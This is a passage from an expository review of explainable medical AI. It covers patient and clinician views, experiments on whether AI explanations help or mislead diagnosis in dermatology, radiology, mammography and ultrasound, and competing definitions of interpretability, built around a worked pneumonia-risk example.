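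Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help clinicians start trusting a tool but matter less once clinicians have seen it perform well. However, every prediction in the scenarios was correct, so nobody had to deal with a false alarm or a missed patient. The consequences of a mistake also differ from those in the pneumonia example, where a falsely low score can send home someone who needs treatment. Here, a false alarm brings a nurse to the bedside unnecessarily.

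*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 interview and focus-group studies. In one, 13 physicians and seven nurses who already used AI to detect sepsis at an American hospital were also generally willing to trust it without fully understanding it, though they worried that relying on it too much would erode their skills.

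Doctors can't always explain their own diagnoses, as Clancey found with MYCIN's physicians, and many are used to acting on a senior colleague's hunch. They may see little reason to demand more explanation from a program with a better record. But a junior doctor in Rahman and colleagues' study expected staff to trust data "in black and white" over someone's gut feeling. If that doctor is right, staff could trust an unexplained output of 0.15 for the pneumonia patient over a nurse's correct but unexplained worry.

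### What patients say they want

In an international survey led by the Technical University of Munich, 70.2 per cent of patients thought it important that medical AI be explainable, meaning that users could see the steps leading to its conclusions (Hellmich, 2025). Slightly more, 72.9 per cent, wanted physicians to make the final decision. The survey covered 13,806 patients in 43 countries, according to Refractor. However, "the steps" suggests a trace of the computation, which would answer few of the pneumonia patient's questions.

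Many patients interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) thought information about AI became relevant only when they needed to understand their condition or discuss their care. One said of the doctor, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to be told when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Some physicians regarded telling patients about the use of AI as part of respecting their autonomy, while others doubted its value.

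Patients also ask for things that an explanation of a single prediction does not provide. Kuo and colleagues include a study of 20 patients attending a Dutch hospital for CT scans, whose concerns included proof that the technology works, personal contact and who would be accountable. *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2026) reports a 2026 American poll in which accuracy outweighed every other attribute tested, and having a clinician present made people 18.4 per cent more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit.

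Patients and doctors only partly agree on which kinds of explanation they prefer. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of clinical scenarios in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations. The patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. For the pneumonia patient, a mechanistic explanation might describe how fluid in the lung keeps oxygen out of the blood, while a counterfactual one would be that the hospital would have admitted them if they did not have asthma. Counterfactuals may appeal to patients because they want to know what could change their situation, though this one would not help the patient change anything.

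Alam and Mueller tested how patients' satisfaction changes over the course of an illness. Eighty students played patients with stomach pain who consulted a simulated program, MediBot, over six imaginary weeks. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause, and later changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease. One group saw a chart of the probabilities each week, with reasons for each decision. A second group first read a tutorial explaining that MediBot starts with the most likely disease and may have to correct the diagnosis later. A control group received no explanation.

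The weekly reasons improved satisfaction during the weeks when the first diagnosis was failing, but made little difference before or after. The tutorial did not improve satisfaction even then, but by the end, students who had read it understood better than the control group why MediBot had changed its diagnosis. A hospital that judged the tutorial by satisfaction alone would therefore have dropped something that helped people understand. In a second experiment, written reasons worked better when combined with pictures or examples than on their own. The participants were healthy students with an invented illness, so the results may not apply to frightened patients.

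Doctors already vary their explanations in this way. In earlier interviews with physicians, Alam found that they used test results, images, analogies, logical arguments and emotional appeals, and chose among them based on the stage of the diagnosis and the patient's age, education and culture.

Patients now sometimes use AI to understand their physician's reasoning. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) found that people who said AI had helped them do this also tended to trust physicians more. Disagreements between the AI and the physician were uncommon, and when they occurred, most patients asked for clarification, considered the AI's answer in light of what the doctor had told them, or saw another physician. The study does not establish that the AI increased patients' trust, since people who already trust their doctor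 may be more willing to accept an explanation that supports the doctor.

### What developers and auditors need

Clinicians in Rahman and colleagues' study wanted explanations to be short and optional. An engineer repairing a model needs more detail. If the pneumonia model's error leads to the wrong person being sent home, the engineer has to find out which input caused the error, which other patients it affects and whether it returns after retraining. An auditor, who checks the model for a hospital or regulator, also has to look for failures that nobody has reported.

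*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) audited language models' explanations by removing medical concepts the models had cited as reasons and checking whether their answers depended on them. The answers depended on only 19.2 per cent of 156 cited symptoms, compared with 31.8 per cent of 170 anatomical findings. In one case, a model cited unusual physical features, the mother's substance use, heart defects and two diseases, but only the heart defects and diseases affected its answer.

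A doctor who has checked the findings might reasonably ignore this distinction, but an auditor cannot, because the next patient may have the same physical features but a normal heart. As with Afolabi and colleagues' deletion test, some of the other findings may still have been real reasons. However, the researchers found that accuracy and consistent explanations did not guarantee that the cited reasons had led to the answer, so an auditor has to test for this separately.

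*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recommends assessing separately whether the facts a model cites support its present answer and whether the model can identify a realistic change to the case that would make a different answer more appropriate. A model may do well on one and badly on the other, so a single score for explanation quality could hide a failure. The same audit checks whether an answer stays the same when the researchers add a demographic description to the start of the question. A doctor treating one patient sees only one version of the case, so could not notice that the model would have answered differently for someone else.

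Explanations can mislead even people with technical training. *Clinicians' Voice* cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists also relied too heavily on models that came with explanations.

### Three answers about one patient

Baydili and colleagues recommend telling patients in plain language what a result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options. They also advise doctors to keep the program's estimate separate from their own recommendation. The three example answers below, about the pneumonia patient's score, are written with that advice in mind.

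The explanation for the doctor would read: "Asthma lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.15, below the admission threshold of 0.20. Past patients with asthma went to intensive care, so the score does not estimate this patient's risk at home. Asthma makes the low oxygen more dangerous. The patient should be admitted despite the score."

A doctor could tell the patient, "You have an infection in your lung, and it is keeping your oxygen low. Your asthma makes that more dangerous. A computer program estimated that your risk was low enough for you to go home, but it learned from people with asthma who had intensive care. We can't rely on its estimate for you, and I recommend that you stay in hospital."

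An explanation for the developer could read: "The model computes 0.10 × 2.5 × 0.6. The factor of 0.6 applies to everyone with asthma, so none of them can score above 0.15, which is below the threshold. The factor reflects intensive care, which the model has no input for. If it were changed to 1, patients with both asthma and low oxygen would be admitted. Those with asthma and normal oxygen would rise from 0.06 to 0.10 and still be sent home. We cannot tell from the records whether sending them home is safe."

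| Fact | Doctor | Patient | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model multiplies 0.10, 2.5 and 0.6. | No | No | Yes |
| Asthma lowered the score. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Past patients with asthma had intensive care. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asthma makes this patient's illness more dangerous. | Yes | Yes | No |
| No patient with asthma can reach the threshold. | No | No | Yes |

If the three answers were summaries of one explanation, a writer could produce each by cutting a fuller account. A complete trace of the computation could not be that account, because it lacks the only fact all three answers share, the one about intensive care. An account that also covered the records, the disease and the decision would contain everything needed, but it would combine answers to several different questions. On the pragmatic view, the three answers are therefore separate explanations. Someone who puts faithfulness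 first would say that only the parts about the computation explain the prediction.

The three answers also depend on partly different facts. If an engineer discovered that the factor of 0.6 came from a clerical error in recording asthma and had nothing to do with intensive care, all three would need correcting. But if a scan showed that the patient had a blood clot in the lung instead of an infection, the doctor and the patient would need new answers, while the developer's description of the model would still be right.

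The three answers therefore summarize one account of the score and the records, but any explanation of the patient's lungs or the decision to admit is separate. A hospital could keep the shared account in one place and use it for all three answers. Otherwise, an engineer might correct the asthma factor while doctors kept giving patients the old reason for distrusting the score.

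## Experiments on whether explanations improve diagnosis

To test whether an explanation helps people diagnose correctly, researchers have to give them cases with known answers and count the mistakes. Several groups have done this since 2023, and their results seem to conflict.

### What an experiment has to compare

A doctor who gets a diagnosis and an explanation from a model may do better than one working alone just because the model is good at diagnosis. To test the explanation, researchers need to compare doctors who see only the model's diagnosis with doctors who see the same diagnosis and the explanation. They also need to include cases in which the model is wrong and score those separately.

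Suppose doctors use a model that is right 90 per cent of the time to decide which pneumonia patients to admit. They follow it in 60 per cent of cases without an explanation and 80 per cent with one, regardless of whether the model is right. Their accuracy rises from 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 per cent to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent, but only because they follow a usually correct model more often. They are no better at noticing its mistakes and now follow more of them. If the model had been right only half the time, the same explanation would not have changed their accuracy.

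Researchers therefore sort decisions into four groups.

| | Doctor follows the model | Doctor sets it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a model. A useful explanation would reduce either over-reliance or under-reliance without increasing the other. An explanation that only makes people follow the model more will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

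In an early experiment of this kind, published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. An ordinary model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The researchers also used deliberately flawed models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The heat maps could have alerted clinicians to a problem with the flawed models, but they did little to prevent the loss of accuracy.

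### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) reports two experiments on skin images. In the first, 623 people without medical training each saw 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two for every participant.

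Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw a heat map made with Grad-CAM, a third saw similar images with the label the AI had predicted, and a fourth read an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's judgement without AI.

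| Added to the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats come in the same order in every column. Those that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if the explanations mainly made people follow the AI more often. The language model's text did more harm than the bare prediction, and the difference was statistically significant. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for the published version.

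Even poor explanations could persuade people. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how much they could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people who read the language model's text still did about 12 points better than those who saw a heat map. They could hardly have learned to recognise a melanoma from a poor explanation, so they were probably just accepting the AI's diagnosis.

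In one case, the AI wrongly labelled an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma. GPT-4V then explained the label by writing that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Doctors do look for asymmetry when checking for melanoma. A dermatologist would know that harmless moles can be asymmetric too, but a lay reader has no reason to suspect it.

When the AI was wrong, the language model's explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy, so people could not rely on their own doubts to decide when to see a doctor.

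### Physicians diagnosing skin disease

The second experiment used the same four formats but gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each image instead of choosing between two answers. The images covered 34 conditions, but most showed one of four that doctors tend to diagnose less well on dark skin. The AI was correct about 79 per cent of the time.

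Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5 per cent of cases. AI raised this by about 21 percentage points on average. The prediction alone helped most, adding 25.8 points, and the language model's text helped least, adding 17.7. Zewe's MIT News article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but the difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with the text being anywhere from about 21 points worse than the prediction alone to about 4 points better. With only about 38 physicians for each format, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference or produced one by chance.

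Wrong predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy in any format. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes their expertise as a firewall. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

This is plausible, but the physicians also had much less accuracy to lose. They were right 11.5 per cent of the time without help, so bad advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points, whereas the lay people started at about 70 per cent. A physician who does not recognise a rash and accepts the AI's wrong answer has relied on it too much, but their accuracy stays the same because they would have been wrong anyway.

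Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as "deferential" if their diagnoses were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. This is better evidence for the effect of expertise, since both groups did the same task. Still, a student could be classed as deferential either for abandoning a correct diagnosis because of the AI or for never having heard of the disease. Each participant also saw only two or three cases in which the AI was wrong.

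The language model's text may also have helped the physicians judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 when they read the text and 0.08 when they worked without AI. This could matter even if the first diagnosis is no more accurate, because a doctor who knows when they are unsure can order a biopsy or refer the patient to a specialist.

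### Radiologists reading step-by-step explanations

An experiment on radiologists seems to show the opposite. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists each assess 20 published cases. Each case had a short history and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group had no AI assistance. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for and against each, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

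The step-by-step group was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group shown a single diagnosis. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no AI.

But the groups did not see the same predictions, because asking GPT-4 to explain its answer step by step also changed which diagnoses it gave. It was right in 80 per cent of cases with that instruction and 75 per cent without it. In a set of 20 cases, that is one more correct diagnosis, which could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The group shown a single diagnosis did not test the effect of the prediction alone either, because GPT-4 often added a few sentences of reasons.

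Spitzer and colleagues checked whether more accurate AI answers explained the advantage of the step-by-step format. After they adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step format as with the single diagnosis. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0 per cent with the step-by-step explanation, 89.6 per cent with the single diagnosis and 95.8 per cent with the list. They note that the second check leaves out cases where the AI's help could have made a larger difference. It is still the cleaner of the two comparisons, and it leaves open how much the explanation itself contributed.

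The researchers think the step-by-step text helped radiologists judge whether the AI was right. Their figures for how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched the AI's only partly support this. The first column below covers cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both right, and the second covers cases where both were wrong.

| Format | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
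|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 90.8% | 30.4% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 80.0% |

Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses far more often with the step-by-step explanation than with the list, but no more often than with the single diagnosis. They also accepted 94.0 per cent of correct diagnoses that came with a faulty step-by-step explanation. If they had been using the explanation to check the diagnosis, its faults would probably have led more of them to reject it.

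The result for the list is more striking because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses, and a list that compares them looks like a good answer to a contrast question. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses feels complete, so doctors stop looking for others. The list's top answer was also wrong more often, in 35 per cent of cases.

### Marks on scans

Many hospital programs explain a finding by marking it on the image. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 novices (trainees or doctors from other specialties) looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. Each person read the scans three times: without AI, with a prediction alone, and with a prediction plus marks on the scan. The AI was right in 80 per cent of cases.

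When the annotated advice was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. With such advice, someone who is right 80 per cent of the time unaided would be right about 88 per cent of the time. However, this figure combines the effects of the marks and the prediction, so it cannot show how much the marks added.

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier account of what appears to be the same trial. It reports that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly in difficult cases where there was a bleed. People can under-rely only on advice they receive, so the comparison must be with the plain prediction, and the reduction is evidence that the marks themselves helped. A doctor who doubts a report of bleeding can look again at the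 marked spot and may see a faint bleed they had missed.

According to both accounts, ignoring correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. This result depends partly on the AI's error rate. The AI was right about 40 of the 50 scans and wrong about 10, so readers had four times as many chances to ignore correct advice as to follow wrong advice. With a less accurate model, readers with the same habits could have done more harm by following wrong advice.

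An earlier experiment shows why researchers need to include wrong advice. In 2023, researchers showed eight chest X-rays to 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. They varied whether the advice came with a mark on the X-ray and whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that accuracy was highest when the advice came with a mark and was labelled as coming from an AI. But all the advice was correct, so a doctor who agreed with everything would have had a perfect score, and the experiment could not show whether the marks also made wrong advice more convincing.

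In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and heat maps, with at least a month between readings. To make some of the AI's advice wrong, the researchers secretly moved its rating for 30 per cent of the mammograms up or down by one category on a standard scale of suspicion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports how often the radiologists followed the altered advice.

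| Order | AI alone | AI with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice first | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Radiologist's reading first | 33.9% | 17.2% |

The heat maps roughly halved over-reliance, whereas in the experiment on moles they slightly increased the harm from wrong predictions. One possible reason is that the radiologists know what a suspicious area looks like and can tell when a map highlights normal tissue.

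The study's design allows two other explanations for the improvement. The radiologists always saw the heat maps in the third round, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice might explain some of it. The errors were also artificial. If the heat maps still showed what the original model had responded to, a map could have contradicted the altered rating next to it. When a real model makes a mistake, the map and the rating come from the same computation, so the map may support the mistake. With only six readers from one hospital, the study shows that heat maps can accompany less over-reliance, but not how often they would in practice.

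A mark can't help readers find a cancer that the AI misses, because the AI doesn't mark it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 test mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, apparently reporting on the same study, says that when the AI missed a cancer, the share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye tracking showed that readers also spent less time looking at those cancers. The study did not test explanations, but most visual explanations don't address this kind of error. The pneumonia patient faces a similar danger from a reassuring output.

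### Differences between individual clinicians

Some clinicians can do worse with an explanation even when average performance does not fall. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The clinicians did so in three stages, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model had found similar to the current one.

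The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and then to 14.3 with the explanation. The second improvement was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had used its estimates unchanged.

Between the last two stages, individual clinicians' results ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. The clinician who got 4.6 days worse had found it interesting to see how the AI reached its estimate. Another, who changed little, thought that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed. In general, the clinicians who said the explanations had helped were the ones who improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would improve.

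Nicolson and colleagues also developed a way to measure appropriate reliance on a model's numerical estimates, which are rarely exactly right. For each image, they checked whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and whether the clinician then moved closer to the model. They counted the reliance as appropriate if both were true or neither was.

Suppose a fetus is 200 days old, and a sonographer first estimates 220. If the model says 206 and the sonographer changes the estimate to 212, the reliance was appropriate. If the model says 230 and the sonographer changes it to 225, that is over-reliance. If the model says 206 and the sonographer stays at 220, it is under-reliance. A second measure, the weight of advice, gives the size of the change as a fraction of the original gap. With p₁ and p₂ for the clinician's first and second estimates and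 m for the model's,

weight of advice = (p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − m)

The score for the move from 220 to 212 is 8 / 14, or about 0.57. A clinician who ignored the model would score 0, and one who adopted its estimate would score 1.

Appropriate reliance was 65.8 per cent with the estimate alone and 69.2 per cent with the explanation. The average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71. Neither change was significant, although the clinicians became slightly more confident. As in the mammography study, the explanation always came last, so practice could also have affected the results. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally calculate a fetus's age from measurements and have no training in judging it by eye.

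Dermatologists' results varied too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, average accuracy rose from 79.9 per cent with plain AI to 82.7 per cent with explanations, a statistically significant gain. With explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Some scores would fall by chance alone, so these figures do not prove that explanations harmed anyone. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations from a similar system made dermatologists more confident and more willing to trust it. But in the mole experiment, DHInsights reports, the language model's text often made lay people more confident in a wrong answer when the AI was wrong.

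### Who goes first

A hospital can show doctors the AI's advice immediately or after they have recorded a diagnosis. If the doctor treating the pneumonia patient first writes "admit" and then sees a score of 0.15, the disagreement gives them a reason to look for a mistake. If they see the score first, they may never consider admission.

Xu and colleagues had half their participants make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice and then reconsider it with the advice. The other half made a diagnosis with the advice on screen and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. The two groups' final diagnoses were about equally accurate, both among lay people and among physicians.

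Seeing the advice first seemed to make people more deferential. Among lay people, the share who were deferential was 8.4 points higher on average, though this was not significant after adjustment. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in those who read the language model's text, but with only about 19 physicians for each combination of format and order, that is roughly four people. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that expertise protects doctors from a persuasive explanation. According to Zewe, the researchers suggest asking users for their own diagnosis first and then having the AI point out other conditions to consider.

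People who commit to a diagnosis before seeing AI advice may ignore good advice. *Calibrating Reliance*, a 2026 study, had more than 300 medical professionals work in this order on six kinds of diagnostic task, including knee MRI scans and heart tracings. AI advice raised their accuracy by only about 2 points on average. Appropriate reliance was well below 50 per cent, and ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference when they saw them afterwards.

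In the mammography study, it hardly mattered whether the doctor or the model went first. The better order probably depends on whether over-reliance or under-reliance on the model is more likely and more harmful. Under-reliance may be the greater danger with a highly accurate model that detects faint bleeds. The doctor should go first with the pneumonia model, because it is wrong about every patient with asthma and low oxygen.

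### Why the results conflict

The two experiments with language models produced explanations in different ways. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4V write an explanation supporting a diagnosis that a separate network had already made. Spitzer and colleagues had GPT-4 produce the diagnosis and the explanation together, and the instruction to explain also improved the diagnosis. A hospital that had a language model explain its diagnoses step by step might get better diagnoses as well as explanations, while adding a language model to an existing image classifier would provide only the explanations.

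The readers also differed in what they could check. A radiologist who reads that a patient has masses in the liver can look for them on the scan and knows which cancers spread there. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border can see that the border is a little uneven, but can't tell whether it is uneven enough to matter. A primary care physician is somewhere in between, and in the skin experiment had only a photograph, without the patient's history.

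We cannot tell from these differences whether expertise or the task mattered more, because the experiments did not give the same task and explanations to lay people, generalists and specialists. The better results for explanations come mostly from specialists working in their own field, such as the radiologists and dermatologists. But the physicians who gained least from the language model's text were also experts compared with the lay people who gained most.

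The error rate affects the overall result even if people's behaviour stays the same. In the mole experiment, the language model's text added 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points to the effect of the bare prediction when the AI was right, and cost an extra 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the text changes overall accuracy by

4.8p − 6.5(1 − p)

This is positive whenever p, the AI's accuracy, is above about 0.58. The text adds about 2.9 points at the 83 per cent accuracy used in the experiment, and would add about 4.2 points if the AI were right 95 per cent of the time. An explanation that only makes people more likely to follow the AI's advice can therefore seem more helpful as models improve.

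That calculation assumes that people react to a mistake the same way however rare mistakes are. But they may check less carefully when the AI is nearly always right, so the loss from each error could grow. The calculation also counts every error equally, although missing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a harmless mole. In the experiment, most of the lay people's improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

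Researchers deliberately set the error rates high in these studies so that they would have enough mistakes to study. The AI was wrong in about a fifth of cases in the head-scan trial and the skin experiments, and the mammography researchers altered 30 per cent of the ratings, far more than a hospital would accept. Participants who see a mistake every few cases have reasons to distrust the AI that a doctor using a better program would not have.

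The models are also old. The head-scan trial took place in 2023 and the mammography readings in 2024, and both experiments with language models used versions of GPT-4. Today's models make fewer diagnostic errors, which would reduce the total harm from over-reliance. They also write better arguments, which could make the remaining errors harder to spot, particularly for people without medical training. The experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

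### Comparisons still missing

None of these experiments varied only whether an explanation was faithful to the model. Xu and colleagues compared text with heat maps and similar images, which differ in length, style and what a reader can check, as well as in how well they describe the model. Most of the dispute about explanation concerns faithfulness, but these results neither support nor refute the claim that faithful explanations help doctors. A language model's text might persuade lay people just as much if it described the classifier correctly.

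They also did not include a placebo. Any explanation adds something to the screen and makes people spend longer on the case, which might change their answers regardless of the explanation's content. Researchers studying brain aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, have shown how to control for a similar effect of AI itself. They built a sham program that detects almost no aneurysms but raises about as many false alarms as a working one, then had 28 radiologists from seven hospitals read scans with each program without knowing which was which. If radiologists do better with the working program, the improvement must come from its ability to find aneurysms rather than from the mere presence of AI. This method could be adapted to explanations by pairing each prediction with a heat map from another patient, or with text that repeats the diagnosis at length without giving reasons.

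The experiments also measured answers to test cases over a short period. They did not follow patients to see whether better explanations led to better treatment, and in most of them doctors could not examine the patient or order another test. Nicolson and colleagues note that a clinician who uses a diagnostic program for years might learn when its explanations are worth reading, or might stop reading them.

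An experiment with the pneumonia model could directly test how the faithfulness of an explanation affects doctors' decisions. Every doctor would see the score of 0.15 and the recommendation to send the patient home. One group would see nothing more. A second would also read, "Asthma lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.15," which is faithful but odd. A third would read, "Low oxygen and asthma both strain the lungs, which raises the risk," which is about as long and more convincing but misdescribes the model. A fourth would read a sentence of the same length that gave no reason. The researchers would count how many doctors in each group admitted the patient. They would then repeat the test with a patient for whom the model is right, to check whether the faithful sentence had simply made doctors distrust every score.

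## Attempts to fix one definition, in research and in law

Researchers who test explanations must first decide what counts as one, and they have not agreed. Blackman and Veerapen note that ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists use "explainability" for several related concepts. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) report that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency". Several groups have tried to settle on one definition, but lawmakers have had to write rules without an agreed one.

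### Two early attempts

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, which he thought covered more than one concept. Some researchers used it for transparency, meaning that a person can understand how the model works. Others used it for post-hoc explanations, such as saliency maps and written reasons, which often don't show how the model works.

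Lipton also distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can do its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input and parameter has a meaning a person can understand. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the fitting procedure well enough to know, for example, that it will always reach the same solution. The pneumonia model has all three properties. If it had forty inputs, each with its own factor, a doctor could still read any one factor but could hardly do the whole calculation during a consultation. Lipton rejected the claim that linear models and decision trees are always interpretable, because a compact neural network can be easier to follow than an enormous tree.

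People are not transparent in any of these ways, but they can give reasons for what they did. Someone who calls doctors interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable may therefore be using the word in two senses.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to people in terms they understand. They conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive, and proposed to make progress through experiments, which could test explanations with experts doing real tasks or with lay people doing simplified ones. Researchers could also use a stand-in measure, such as the number of rules in a model, once human experiments had shown that it was a good one.

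At least one of the proposed tests is better than the definition at detecting false explanations. The sentence "Low oxygen and asthma both strain the lungs, which raises the risk" is easy to understand, so it satisfies the definition unless "explain" already implies truth. In one test, experimenters give people an explanation and a new case, then ask them to predict the model's output. A doctor who had read the sentence would wrongly expect patients with asthma to score higher than those without, which would reveal the error. Another test could miss it, because people only choose the better of two explanations, and many would probably choose this one.

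Doshi-Velez and Kim also said that people don't need explanations if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system so well that they trust it. Otherwise, the need comes from incompleteness, which differs from uncertainty. If the hospital is unsure whether 15 or 17 in a hundred patients with low oxygen and asthma die, that is uncertainty, and more records will reduce it. The incompleteness is that the model predicts deaths under usual care while the hospital needs to know who would survive at home, and more records won't fix that. This is a good account of why the pneumonia model needs explaining, but it doesn't specify what the explanation should contain.

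### Evidence and interpretation

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, divide an explanation into two parts. Evidence is any objective information that comes from the model, such as its weights or its output for an altered case. An interpretation is the meaning that a person gives to the evidence. Applying an interpretation to evidence produces an explanation, which must answer a user's "why" question. In symbols,

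E = g(e, x, ŷ, M)

where M is the model, x the input, ŷ the prediction, e the evidence and g the interpretation.

Separating the evidence from its interpretation helps to locate mistakes. If an engineer switches off the asthma input and the score rises from 0.15 to 0.25, the two scores are the evidence. They show that asthma lowered the score, but not that asthma protects the lungs. Rizzo and colleagues give the real example of attention weights, numbers inside many language models that set how much the network draws on each word. Researchers commonly took a large weight to mean that the word was important to the answer. Later studies disproved this interpretation, although the weights were real.

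Rizzo and colleagues also suggest a way to score an explanation's faithfulness. Let εᵢ be how much of the model's step i the evidence bears on, and φᵢ how accurately the interpretation describes that step. The score could then be

Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ

An explanation that is fully accurate (φ = 1) about a step with ε = 0.2 scores 0.20, which is lower than the 0.25 for an explanation that is half accurate (φ = 0.5) about a step with ε = 0.5. Rizzo and colleagues offer the formula only as an example, but any single score has to trade accuracy against coverage, and their definition does not specify how.

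A more serious problem is that the definition requires the evidence to come from the model. What the hospital learned about intensive care from its doctors therefore does not count as evidence, and neither does the fluid in the patient's lungs. Rizzo and colleagues say people should also examine where a model's data came from, but they do not include this in the definition.

### A definition by panel

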